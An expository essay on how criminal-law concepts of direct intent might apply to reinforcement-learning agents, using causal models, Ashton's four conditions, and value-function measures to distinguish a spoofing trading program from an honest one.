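# Direct intent in learning agents: causing a result and desiring it

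## Learning agents, causal models and the question of intent

Direct intent is the highest mental state that criminal law recognises. A person directly intends a result when they act in order to cause it, rather than merely foreseeing or risking it. With most machines, nobody needs to ask whether the machine itself intends a result, because a device such as a timer or an autopilot carries out steps that somebody wrote, and its purposes are that person's.

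Software that learns its own behaviour is harder to read in this way. Suppose a bank trains a trading program to make as much money as it can within fixed limits on risk, without telling it how. After months of practice, the program regularly places large sell orders, which other traders take as a sign of plentiful supply. The price dips, and the program buys at the lower price, then cancels its sell orders before anyone accepts them. A human trader who did this on purpose would be spoofing, which US law forbids. The bank wanted only profit, and its wishes do not settle whether the cancelled orders were meant to push the price down or were genuine offers that the program withdrew when the price moved. That depends on what the program was aiming at, which in turn depends on what could count as an aim in a program.

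### How a reinforcement learner works

Much of the discussion concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, guided by a score. Ding (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the idea is "to specify what the agent should want" and to leave open how it should behave.

Suppose a garden robot carries tools from a shed to a house. Its situation at any moment is its *state*: at the shed, in the flower bed, on the first or second stretch of path, or at the house. In each state it chooses between *actions*. At the shed, for example, it can cut across the flower bed or take the path. After each step it receives a number called the *reward*, which here is 10 for arriving at the house and 0 for every other step. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With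 γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth.

The *value function* combines all of these. V(s) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows its policy:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in s and following the policy

Here r₀ is the reward for the next step, r₁ is the reward for the step after that, and E is the average over chance events. If the robot's policy is to cut across, its next step from the flower bed earns 10, so V(flower bed) = 10. The shed is one step further back, so its value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The path takes one more step, so under a policy of using it the shed's value is only 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A robot that maximises discounted reward will therefore trample the flowers, although its designer never mentioned them and did not want them trampled. It is not obvious from the flower bed's value of 10 whether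 the robot intended to trample them.

The robot can arrive at these numbers in more than one way. If it has a model of the garden, which records where each action leads and with what probability, it can calculate the numbers in advance. In value iteration, the robot starts with an arbitrary guess for the value of every state, replaces each guess with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. An agent that uses a model to predict where its actions will lead is *model-based*. The designer may supply the model, or the agent may learn it.

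A *model-free* agent acts without any such prediction. Q-learning, a classic example, stores an estimate for each pair of state and action of the discounted reward to come from taking that action in that state. After every step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate in the new state. Suppose all estimates begin at zero and each update covers half the distance. The first time the robot walks from the flower bed to the house, the estimate for that step rises from 0 to 5. On the next trip, the robot earns no reward for cutting across from the shed, but it reaches a state where the best estimate is 5, so the estimate for cutting across rises to 2.25. After many trips, the two estimates settle near 10 and 9. The robot now heads for the flower bed every time, although it has not stored the fact that cutting across leads there.

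Ding explains that Q-learning reaches the same optimal values a planner would compute if states and actions are finite, rewards are bounded, updates shrink at a suitable rate and every state-action pair is tried infinitely often. A robot that plans and one trained by Q-learning can therefore behave identically, although only the planner contains a prediction of what it is about to do. Any definition of intent that requires foresight has to address how it applies to the robot without that prediction. Some learning agents also have no value function to inspect. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, and the simplest of them, REINFORCE, does so using only the rewards from sampled runs.

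### Causal models and actual causes

To intend a result is to act so as to cause it, and formal work on intent uses *causal models* to define causing. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) describes the world with variables, and each variable inside the model has an equation that states how it depends on the others. Some factors, such as the weather or a coin toss, come from outside the model. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) calls a full assignment of values to these outside factors a *setting*; Halpern and Pass call it a context. If the model has no feedback loops, the setting determines all the other values, which can be found by solving the equations in order. Ward and colleagues leave the equation for the agent's decision blank until a policy fills it in, which lets a causal model represent a reinforcement learner.

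An *intervention* replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value. This may change variables downstream, but not those upstream. In the garden, crushed flowers are good evidence that the robot came through, but setting the flowers to "crushed" in the model doesn't change the robot's route. Interventions give counterfactual questions a definite meaning. To find out what would have happened if the robot had taken the path, we keep the same setting, replace the equation for the route with "path", and solve the model again.

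Such a model can represent the world as it is (an objective model) or as the agent believes it to be (a subjective model). A robot may crush flowers in the objective model even though its subjective model contains no flowers. Ward and colleagues normally judge what an agent intends by its subjective model, but use the objective model to infer intentions from behaviour.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes *actual* causation, in which one particular event causes another, from general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". Under the standard legal test, an act causes a result if the result would not have occurred but for the act. This but-for test works in most cases but fails when a backup is present. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters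 it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, so by the but-for test she did not cause it to shatter, a conclusion hardly anyone accepts.

Halpern's remedy needs a model with enough detail in it. Let each variable be 1 for yes and 0 for no: Suzy throws (ST), Billy throws (BT), Suzy's rock hits (SH), Billy's rock hits a bottle that is still intact (BH), the bottle shatters (BS). Outside factors decide who throws, and the other equations are:

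- SH = 1 exactly when ST = 1
- BH = 1 exactly when BT = 1 and SH = 0
- BS = 1 exactly when SH = 1 or BH = 1

When both throw, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. If we intervene to set ST to 0, the bottle still breaks, because Billy's rock hits it instead. But Billy's rock did not actually hit an intact bottle, so we can hold BH at 0. If we then set ST to 0 again, nothing hits the bottle and it survives. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause. The same test fails for Billy, because his throw would matter only if SH were 0, and SH was actually 1.

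In general, an event is an actual cause of a result if both happened and, with some set of other variables frozen at their actual values, changing the event would have prevented the result. A final condition excludes causes with unnecessary parts, so dropping a cigarette can cause a fire, but dropping a cigarette and sneezing cannot. Halpern and Pass describe a cause as a but-for cause conditional on something true. Halpern and Judea Pearl's original 2001 definition also allowed one to suppose things that did not happen. Supposing that Billy never threw makes the result depend on Suzy's throw, but supposing that Suzy never threw makes it depend on Billy's, so the definition needed another condition to rule out Billy's throw as a cause. Halpern found that allowing only actual values makes that extra condition unnecessary. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) searches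 systematically through the sets of variables that could be frozen and also finds that Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not.

The verdict depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model omits SH and BH, the two throws play the same part in the equations, so no definition could tell Suzy's throw from Billy's. Halpern concedes that he knows no convincing way to argue that a definition of cause is the right one, only ways to show that it is useful. His definition is useful for studying intent because, without the refinement, a trading program would not count as having caused a fall in price if a second program would otherwise have caused the same fall a moment later.

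### Mental states in criminal law

Suzy and Billy both threw in order to break the bottle, but only Suzy broke it, so what a person aims at can differ from what they cause. Criminal law grades a person's mental state on a separate scale, which Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) sets out in order. A person acts with purpose if they consciously desire the result; with knowledge if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow; recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it; and negligently if they are unaware of such a risk but should have been aware. English lawyers call purpose direct intent, and their oblique intent corresponds roughly to knowledge. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates the scale with a glass at a rooftop restaurant. One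 patron throws it at a rival fan below, hoping to hit him. Another drops it on the crowd, all but certain that it will hit someone, though that is not the goal. A third stands it on the ledge, aware that it may well fall. A fourth also stands it there but doesn't notice the danger, which a reasonable person would have seen. American federal statutes do not define these states uniformly, but federal courts sometimes take guidance from the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute from which the Service draws its terms.

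Often the scale only grades a harm that exists whatever the person intended. When one person unlawfully kills another, the killer's state of mind helps to decide whether the crime is murder or manslaughter. Threats work similarly. In *Counterman*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that whether a message is a threat depends on what it conveys to the recipient, and that the sender's state of mind bears on whether the government may punish it.

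Other wrongs require intent. Traders can lawfully cancel orders, but the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade on it. The regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, has stated that recklessness is not enough. Attempted crimes also require intent, because the harm may never occur and the person's aim is what makes the act an attempt.

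Learning systems raise the sharpest difficulty for this second group of wrongs. When a robot injures someone, the injury is visible, and a court can look for a careless human behind it. But a trading program that cancels most of its orders may have done nothing wrong. A legitimate program might cancel often because prices move quickly, while a spoofing program might cancel no more than average because it spoofs only under special conditions. Without an account of what it means for a program to aim at cancellation, a regulator cannot tell whether spoofing took place, and a bank that wants to stay within the law cannot test for it before release.

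### Intent apart from consciousness, personhood and blame

Discussions of AI and crime tend to mix several questions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists together the lack of legal personhood, intent, capacity or knowledge as reasons why an AI agent traditionally cannot bear criminal responsibility. But personhood is a status that the law confers, and it does not depend on having a mind. A company is a legal person without a mind, and *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that courts convict companies by borrowing the intent of a human who acted for them. A crow that bends a wire into a hook to reach food is clearly trying to get the food, yet it has no legal standing. *Operational Agency* also argues that an AI system has no culpable mind to which criminal intent could attach. This is hard to dispute as a claim about who can be convicted, but it leaves open whether the trading program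 placed its orders with the aim of cancelling them.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) says that AI agents "want" things in what it calls a purely behaviourist sense, meaning that they act in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. This leaves open whether they are conscious and whether frustration feels like anything to them. The objection that this use of "want" changes the subject, because the law of intent developed around human minds, looks weak for spoofing at least. The rule against spoofing protects other traders from a false picture of supply and demand, and bait orders mislead them just as much if whoever placed them feels nothing.

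Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, likewise set consciousness and personhood aside and treat intentionality as a profile of behaviour. They propose to score a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and to average the scores. An imagined assistant that drafts contracts scores about 3.0, but they have not yet tried the test on real systems. Even a well-validated score would measure how far a system in general behaves like something with goals, whereas direct intent always concerns a particular result, written in the literature as X = x (the variable X taking the value x). Two assistants might both score 3.0 when only one of them inserted a clause in order to harm the other party.

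Finally, *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives blame and intent separate mathematical definitions. An agent's degree of blame for an outcome depends on how much more likely its action made that outcome than an alternative would have, and is reduced if the alternative would have required a sacrifice from the agent. In one example, six people die unless an agent pulls a lever. If it pulls the lever, five still die and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. An agent that doesn't pull the lever bears no blame for the five deaths. If pulling it would have required no extra sacrifice, the agent's degree of blame for the sixth death is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, whether it wanted that person dead or never considered them.

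## The four conditions of direct intent

An agent can bear most of the blame for a death that it never aimed at, so direct intent needs conditions of its own. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, drew up a set from criminal law and revised it the following year. In its final form, an agent D directly intends a result X = x by performing an action a if four conditions hold:

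- *Free agency:* D could have chosen some other action instead of a.
- *Knowledge:* D is capable of observing or inferring the result X = x.
- *Foreseeable causality:* by D's own current estimate, a can cause x.
- *Aim:* D aims at x or desires it.

Ashton deliberately made the wording only half formal so that courts could apply the definition to any kind of software and use it with any theory of causation. A fully mathematical version would have tied it to one kind of software and one theory.

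### What each condition excludes

The free agency condition excludes an agent that has only one available action. If someone locks the gate to the path and the garden robot cannot stand still, it has to cross the flower bed, so it does not intend the result. The condition requires only that another action be available, even if that action would lead to the same result. If both routes led through flowers, the robot would still meet the condition, although it could not avoid them. Ashton also worries that an agent might learn to reduce its own options to one and so fall outside the definition. A robot that locks the gate itself had a choice when it did so, and the natural reply is to judge its intent at that point.

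The knowledge condition excludes results that the agent has no means of detecting. A robot whose sensors detect only walls and paving cannot intend to crush flowers. The condition covers anything the agent can find out, even if it hasn't done so, because courts sometimes treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. A robot that can detect flowers would therefore still meet the condition if it turned its camera away from the flower bed.

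Under the condition of foreseeable causality, a football supporter who wants a win and can read the scoreboard does not intend the win unless they believe that something they do will affect it. The condition also excludes freak accidents, such as the robot's wheel cutting a buried cable and blacking out the street.

The aim condition excludes effects that the agent foresees but does not aim to cause. In a standard example from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, a man plants a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He knows that the passengers will almost certainly die if it explodes, but he would still collect if the plane were empty. The other three conditions are met, since he could have stayed at home, can find out whether the passengers died, and foresees that his bomb can kill them, so only the aim condition keeps their deaths from counting as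 directly intended.

The wording of the aim condition therefore matters, and the 2021 version had a flaw. In that version, an agent also met the condition if it had other actions that it thought less likely to cause the result. Ashton defended this as what courts do, since they cannot observe a defendant's thoughts. Someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires can hardly deny aiming to harm them. But the insurance bomber could have left his bomb at home, which would have made the deaths less likely, so under this wording he directly intends them. This contradicts Ashton's own discussion of the example, which treats the deaths as obliquely intended. The final version removes this second way of meeting the condition.

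### What the law says about desire

English courts offer little help in defining direct intent. In *R v Moloney* (1985), which reached the House of Lords, a 22-year-old soldier and his stepfather, both very drunk, argued about which of them was faster with a shotgun. The soldier loaded first, his stepfather dared him to pull the trigger, and he did, killing his stepfather from about six feet away. The soldier said that he had not aimed the gun. The trial judge used the standard textbook's definition of intent, under which either desiring a consequence or foreseeing it as probable is enough to intend it. After four hours the jury asked the judge to clarify intent, and then convicted the soldier of murder.

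The Lords substituted a manslaughter conviction. Lord Bridge called the textbook's definition unsatisfactory and potentially misleading. His "golden rule" was that judges should rely on the jury's good sense and avoid elaborating on what intent means unless a case strictly requires it.

Jurors can rely on good sense to judge intent when the defendant is a person. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) observe that the law trusts juries to do this partly because it assumes that people share an understanding of the world, and that this assumption fails for algorithms. Jurors can imagine being drunk and dared to fire, but they have no comparable way to understand a trading policy. Programs therefore require a written definition of intent.

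American law is more explicit. Under the Model Penal Code, a person acts purposely towards a result if it is their "conscious object" to cause it. Justice Kagan's summary in *Counterman* uses "consciously desires" instead, but the English cases distinguish intending a result from desiring it. In *R v Mohan* (1976), Lord Justice James described intent as a decision to bring about the offence, so far as that lies in the accused's power, whether or not the accused desired it. Lord Bridge likewise told judges that intention is quite distinct from motive or desire. If the soldier had realised that the gun was pointing at his stepfather's head, he would have intended to kill him despite loving him.

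Writers on intent often use the example of a dental patient who intends to have a rotten tooth pulled but does not look forward to it. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, explains how the patient can still want the extraction by distinguishing two senses of "want". In the narrow sense, people want what attracts them in itself, such as freedom from pain. In the broad sense, they also want whatever they pursue as a means to something else or out of duty. The patient wants the extraction only in the broad sense. People want every result they intend in this broad sense, so judges who deny that intent requires desire are right only about the narrow one.

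The pain of the extraction does nothing to cure the toothache, and a patient who felt none would not mind. Ashton's 2021 version therefore classes the pain as obliquely intended.

Lord Bridge's own example is a man at London airport who, to escape pursuit, boards a plane he knows is bound for Manchester, the last place he wants to be. Lord Bridge held that the man clearly intends to travel to Manchester. But the man needs only to get away, and any destination would do. If engine trouble diverts the plane to Luton, a possibility Lord Bridge mentions, his escape has not failed. Duff asks whether the man's intent depends on his boarding the plane because he believes it is going to Manchester, or only on his knowing that he will end up there. Lord Bridge's reason was that arrival is a "moral certainty", which suggests that the intent rests on knowledge rather than purpose. The example is therefore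 poor evidence that anyone can directly intend a result they do not want in any sense.

"Desire" in the fourth condition therefore has to be read broadly. The agent aims at the result, either for its own sake or for the sake of something else, and need not like it. This reading suits software because an investigator doesn't have to find a feeling in the program. But it leaves unclear what the investigator should look for instead. That might be the values the program assigns to states of the world, or what it would do if the result were impossible to achieve.

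### Seven requirements and how the definition meets them

Ashton first listed twelve features that a definition of intent should have if it is to fit the criminal law, and later kept seven.

| Requirement | Illustration | How the four conditions deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent foresees the causal effect | Nobody intends a freak accident | Foreseeable causality requires it |
| The result need not be likely | An assassin fires from so far away that a hit is improbable, and hits | The action only has to be *able* to cause the result |
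| Foresight and causation are subjective | A man plants a fake bomb that he believes to be real | The agent's own estimate decides |
| Intent does not depend on success | A real bomb fails to explode | The conditions concern the moment of action |
| Whoever intends an end intends the necessary means | A man bribes a mayor in order to expose corruption | A companion definition of means-end intent adds this |
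| Side effects can be obliquely intended | The insurance bomber's passengers | The aim condition leaves them out, and a companion definition covers them |
| Intending a future act requires commitment to it | A trader plans to withdraw an order later | A companion definition of "ulterior" intent adds this |

English law did not always judge foresight from the defendant's point of view. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), a driver carrying stolen goods sped off with a policeman clinging to the car, and shook him off into the path of another vehicle. The House of Lords asked what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and in 1967 Parliament passed a statute to overrule the decision. Under the subjective approach, a defendant's beliefs can help him as well as incriminate him. Ashton cites *Taaffe* (1984), in which a man brought cannabis into the country thinking it was currency, which he believed was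 a crime to import. Importing currency was legal, so on the facts as he believed them he had done nothing illegal.

An investigator may be able to read a program's estimate of a harm's likelihood directly, which no court can do with a person. But Ashton raises the possibility that an algorithm might misjudge that likelihood in its own favour, and so avoid intending the harm. For example, a program that has learned to estimate the chance of crushing flowers as zero cannot directly intend to crush them, even if it crushes many.

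Ashton and Duff disagree about the likelihood condition. Duff agrees that someone can intend to hit a distant target while expecting to miss, but adds that the outcome must depend enough on the agent. On this view, a skilled darts player can intend to hit the triple twenty, while a beginner can only throw towards the top of the board and hope. Nobody can intend to roll a double six with fair dice. Ashton requires only that the agent foresee the result as possible, and holds that it makes sense to speak of intending to win the lottery once the agent has bought a ticket.

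The disagreement matters for a trading program. Whether a large sell order pushes the price down depends on how other traders react, so on Duff's view the program might hope for the fall without intending it. The American offence of spoofing avoids this problem because it requires an intent to cancel the order, and cancelling is mostly up to the program. An offence that required an intent to move prices would still face the problem. Ashton's rule looks better suited to the law here, because a manipulator should not escape liability by choosing schemes that depend heavily on luck.

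The last requirement in the table matters for learning systems because a policy consists of responses to situations that have not yet arisen. Under the companion definition, an agent already intends a future result if it foresees a situation in which it would act with that intent and is committed now to acting that way if the situation occurs. Commitment is hard to prove in a person, but a program's policy no longer changes once training has ended, so an investigator can test what the program will do by running it.

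### Does a program that cancels its orders intend to cancel them?

Suppose the bank's self-taught trading program cancels nearly all its orders. To decide whether it is spoofing, we need to know what it intended when it placed the orders.

The program easily meets the free agency and knowledge conditions, because it could have refrained from placing an order and it can see whether each order is open, filled or cancelled. Causation is slightly harder to establish, because placing an order does not cancel it. The program cancels it later by a separate instruction, so we also have to ask whether the program was committed to giving that instruction. If its policy is frozen, it was committed, at least for certain states of the market. But an honest program with a frozen policy is just as committed to cancelling when prices change, so only the aim condition can distinguish the two programs.

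Two programs that each place 100 large orders and cancel 95 of them can have different intentions. The first offers to buy and sell all day and withdraws each offer when the market moves, since an outdated offer would lose money. It aims to have orders filled, and makes its profit on the five that other traders accept. The second is a spoofing program that places large sell orders to push the price down while it buys cheaply. It tries to avoid having those sell orders filled, so the five that are filled are unintended sales. The spoofing program need not value cancellation for its own sake to directly intend it, because direct intent extends to necessary means. It has to cancel in order to show the market an order without having to honour it.

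A high cancellation rate is still evidence of intent, and an American court has used it as such. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the trader Michael Coscia appealed to the Seventh Circuit against his spoofing conviction and 36-month sentence. His program placed a small order on one side of the market and larger ones on the other, then cancelled the large orders once they had moved the price in favour of the small one. According to the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld*, the court relied heavily on statistics about his cancellation rates in finding that he had intended to cancel. Yet Zwirb, in *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Criminal Conviction for Spoofing*, notes that the court apparently accepted that traders cancel 98% of all orders before they are executed. If so, a program that cancels 98% of its orders is typical, and one that cancels 99% may just be revising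 its prices more quickly.

The court had better evidence than the rate. The program's designer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" (Willkie, *Spoofing Conviction Upheld*, 2017). The court also examined the program's rules for cancelling orders, which, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2017), were consistent with a design to withdraw the large orders whenever they were at risk of being filled. The court reasoned that lawful orders are cancelled only if some later condition arises, whereas a spoofer never intends the order to be filled.

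No designer can give such testimony about a program that taught itself, but an investigator can run the program in a simulated market to see when it cancels orders. A program that cancels orders when the price moves away from them behaves like an ordinary trader, while one that cancels just as a buyer approaches looks more like Coscia's. The second program might, however, be reacting to a sign that the buyer has better information. The simulation has to cover many market conditions because a program may spoof only in some of them.

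### The missing "because"

Duff defines intent in three parts: the agent wants the result, believes that the action might bring it about, and acts *because of* that want and that belief. The belief is needed because someone out for a walk may want to meet Pat and then meet her by chance, without having known that she might be on that path. The third part is needed because an agent may have the want and the belief but act for another reason. For example, a teacher whom Pat has annoyed all term gives her essay the fail grade it deserves. The teacher expects the grade to hurt Pat and wants it to, but may still have marked the essay purely on its merits.

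Ashton's four conditions require an agent to want a result and believe that her action could cause it, but they don't require her to act because of that want and belief. Suppose that a commuter's car has broken down, so she takes the bus to work. She knows that a friend usually rides that bus, and she is glad to find him aboard. She meets all four conditions because she could have called a taxi, she can see whether her friend is there, she foresaw that taking the bus could bring about the meeting, and she wanted to meet him. By the definition, then, she directly intended to meet her friend. But she took the bus to get to work and would have done so even if he had been on holiday.

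The same mistake could make an honest trading program seem guilty. Such a program might place a sell order it would be happy to have filled, and a later rise in prices might make it profitable to withdraw the order. If the program had foreseen and welcomed that possibility, a careless reading of the aim condition would imply that it intended from the start to cancel the order.

One defence is to drop the words "or desires" and rely on "aims". Ashton and Franklin come close to this when they restate the definition in a sentence and describe the result as the agent's goal. This gives the right answer, because meeting the friend was not the commuter's goal in taking the bus. But if a result is someone's goal in acting, they act because of it, so the defence adds Duff's third part under another name. A counterfactual version of the aim condition, based on what the agent would do if the result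 were impossible, also gives the right answer, since the commuter would still take the bus if she could not meet her friend.

Duff explains "because" with two counterfactuals. The agent would not have acted this way without the want and the belief, and would have switched to another action if one had seemed likely to achieve the result much more efficiently. Neither is true of the commuter, who would have taken the bus even if she had not cared about her friend, and would not have changed buses to find him. Duff also offers a "test of failure", under which an agent intends an effect if the agent, when acting, would count the action as a failure without it. In *Hyam* (1974), a woman set fire to a rival's house to frighten her into leaving town, and two children died. Her action would have failed if the house had not caught fire, but not if everyone had survived, so by Duff's test she intended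 the fire and not the deaths. The Lords had nonetheless upheld her murder conviction by three to two, because the majority did not require that she aim at death or injury.

The counterfactuals can give the wrong answer when someone has two sufficient reasons. Suppose a person returns a lost wallet for the reward but would have returned it anyway. Taking away the reward changes nothing, so it seems the person did not intend to get it. Duff replies that the full description of what the finder wants is "to get the reward or to return lost property", and that the finder would not have acted if both prospects had been absent. This resolves the wallet case but makes the commuter's harder. If she would also have taken the bus on a day off just to see her friend, then each reason was sufficient, and what she would have done in other circumstances does not show which reason she acted on that morning.

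A reinforcement learner's action values can be used to tell whether a result is a reason for its choice or only a welcome by-product. At the shed, cutting across the flower bed was worth 9 to the garden robot, and taking the path was worth 8.1. If the robot also gets a reward of 0.5 for scaring a pigeon as it enters the flower bed, cutting across is worth 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. The robot then scares the pigeon on every trip, but this is a by-product, because it would take the same route without that reward. If the pigeon sits on the first stretch of path instead, and scaring it earns 2, the path is worth 2 + 8.1 = 10.1 and the robot takes it. Scaring the pigeon is now a reason for the choice, because without the pigeon the robot would have cut across the flower bed.

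Ashton and Franklin apply Duff's definition to such learners differently. If the designer rewards a result directly, the agent could be said to desire it. If training made an action more probable because it led to that result, they argue, the agent's experience satisfies both the belief condition and the "because" in Duff's definition, although they concede that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. Their reading appears to make even the pigeon in the flower bed an intended result, since its reward of 0.5 helped to reinforce the shortcut. Under Duff's counterfactuals it is not intended, since the agent would have chosen the shortcut without that reward. A reward can therefore help an agent learn an action even if the choice does not depend on it, so the definition has to specify which of these relations "because" refers to.

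Duff also considers dropping the "want" and keeping only the "because". In the broad sense of "want", we say that people want a result if they act because they believe it may follow, so the want seems to add nothing. Duff keeps it because a belief alone gives nobody a reason to act. Knowing that the 9.37 train goes to Glasgow gives someone no reason to catch it unless they want to go there. Likewise, a trading program may predict that a large sell order will push the price down, but the prediction gives the program no reason to place the order unless the program also values the fall or something the fall will cause.

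## What a value function says about desire

Many reinforcement learners store values explicitly, in a value function that assigns a number to every state. Ashton suggests that an investigator could extract an agent's aims or desires from it, at least locally. The qualification is needed because V(s) only measures what the agent can expect under its current policy. The simplest application is to assume that the agent desires the state with the highest value.

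### The goal state that ranks last

Suppose a robot carries a parcel from a starting point, through a door, to an office. It earns 10 on entering the office, which ends the episode, and nothing for any other step. The discount factor is 0.9. The robot can earn nothing more once it is in the office, so V(office) = 0. The step from the door into the office earns 10, so V(door) = 10. The start is one step further back, so V(start) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. The office has the lowest value of the three, although the robot goes there on every trip.

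If the designer rewards the robot for being in a state instead of for the step into it, the office is worth 10, the door 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the start 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

| Bookkeeping | Start | Door | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for the step into the office | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 for being in the office | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The ranking changes only because the designer records the reward at a different time. The robot takes the same route either way, so the change is no evidence of what it wants.

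An investigator can avoid the problem by comparing arrivals instead of states. An arrival is worth the reward for the step plus the discounted value of the new state, r + γV(s′). Under the first scheme, arriving at the office is worth 10 + 0 = 10, arriving at the door is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going back to the start is worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. These equal the state values under the second scheme.

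The door still scores 9, although the robot gets no reward for reaching it, because the office beyond it provides all of its value. If the designer also gave a small reward for reaching the door, we could not tell from the numbers alone whether the door was a goal or a step on the way to one. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, reward functions commonly mix goals and means in this way because the people who write them often include their beliefs about how to reach their goals.

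### Reward, value and surprise

A state might count as desired because it yields reward, because it has a high value, or because it turns out better than the agent expected. The delivery robot earns reward only when it enters the office. The door yields no reward but has a high value. Once the robot is fully trained, no state turns out better than it expected.

Expectation enters through the prediction error δ, which Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, writes as:

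δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the old state, s′ is the new one and r is the reward for the step between them. The error is positive when things go better than the agent estimated and negative when they go worse, and many learning algorithms use it to correct their estimates. When the trained robot reaches the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and when it enters the office, the error is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. On its first delivery, when every estimate was still zero, entering the office produced an error of 10. If desired states were those that turned out better than estimated, the robot would have desired delivery at first and stopped desiring it once it had learned the job.

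Animals show a similar pattern. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes an experiment in which monkeys received apple juice if they pressed the correct lever when a light blinked. At first, activity in their dopamine system, which many neuroscientists interpret as a prediction error, spiked when the juice arrived. After the monkeys had learned the task, it spiked at the light and no longer at the juice, though they presumably still wanted the juice.

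Tomasik tentatively matches the parts of a reinforcement learner to a distinction from neuroscience between liking, learning and wanting. Liking corresponds to reward, learning to prediction error, and wanting to the agent's inclinations to act. Someone can want a thing without liking it, as when an addict craves a drug they don't enjoy. Intent requires only wanting, since a dental patient intends an extraction without liking it. On this scheme, a single prediction error is a poor measure of desire because it corresponds to learning, not wanting.

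### The failure test in numbers

Comparing two prediction errors is more useful. In a test much like Duff's test of failure, the philosopher Anthony Kenny asks whether the agent would be sorry, or would have failed in the endeavour, without the result. A program usually cannot answer such a question, but Ashton and Franklin propose testing for disappointment in agents that have value functions. They give no formula, but a negative prediction error is the obvious candidate.

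Suppose the robot's last step succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise it drops the parcel and the episode ends without reward. The door is now worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Success produces an error of 10 − 8 = +2, and failure produces an error of 0 − 8 = −8. The large negative error fits the idea that the robot was trying to deliver the parcel.

If the last step succeeds with probability only 0.01, the door is worth 0.1, and the errors are +9.9 for success and −0.1 for failure. The disappointment is now very small, although a delivery is worth as much as before. An investigator who looked only for large disappointments would miss every case in which an agent desires a result it is unlikely to get, including the assassin who fires from too far away to expect a hit.

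The gap between the two errors does not shrink. It is 2 − (−8) = 10 in the first case and 9.9 − (−0.1) = 10 in the second. Both errors subtract the same V(door), so the agent's expectation cancels out:

gap = (r + γV(s′) after success) − (r + γV(s′) after failure)

The gap measures how much more the agent values the result than its absence, regardless of how likely the result was. It is therefore a better measure of desire than the size of the disappointment. It also works for model-free agents, because an investigator can compute it from stored values even if the agent never predicted either outcome.

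The gap can distinguish the two trading programs even though each cancels 95 of its 100 large orders. Suppose that, for the spoofing program, a cancelled order is worth 2 and a filled one −6. Placing the order is then worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 6 = 1.6. Cancellation gives an error of +0.4 and a fill gives −7.6, so the gap is 8 in favour of cancellation. For the honest program, suppose a filled order is worth 3 and a cancelled one nothing. Placing the order is then worth 0.15, cancellation gives an error of −0.15 and a fill gives +2.85, so the gap is 3 in favour of a fill. The investigator has to take these averages from the moment the program places the order, because once the price has moved, the honest program may also do better by cancelling.

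An agent can be sorry that a result didn't happen without having failed, and the gap measures only something like being sorry. The garden robot that earned 0.5 for scaring a pigeon in the flower bed valued the shortcut at 9.5. If the pigeon is missing one day, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9.5 = −0.5. The robot loses something it valued, but its choice of route has not failed, because it would have taken the shortcut even without the pigeon. A gap in favour of a result can show that the agent wants it, but testing the "because" in Duff's definition also requires comparing the agent's choice with its other options.

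### Is desire reward, or the expectation of reward?

Philosophers disagree about whether a desire is anything like these numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory identifies desires with dispositions to act. On a common version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Warren Quinn's counterexample, which Pober recounts, is a man who turns on every radio he comes across, but gets no pleasure from doing so and can give no reason for it. The man has the disposition, but it seems wrong to say he wants the radios on.

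For Timothy Schroeder, by contrast, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. In a later version with Nomy Arpaly, to desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward. They argue that the brain's reward system produces the actions and feelings we associate with desire, so desires must be states of that system. On this view, the delivery robot would desire to enter the office, since only that step yields reward, but would not desire the door for its own sake.

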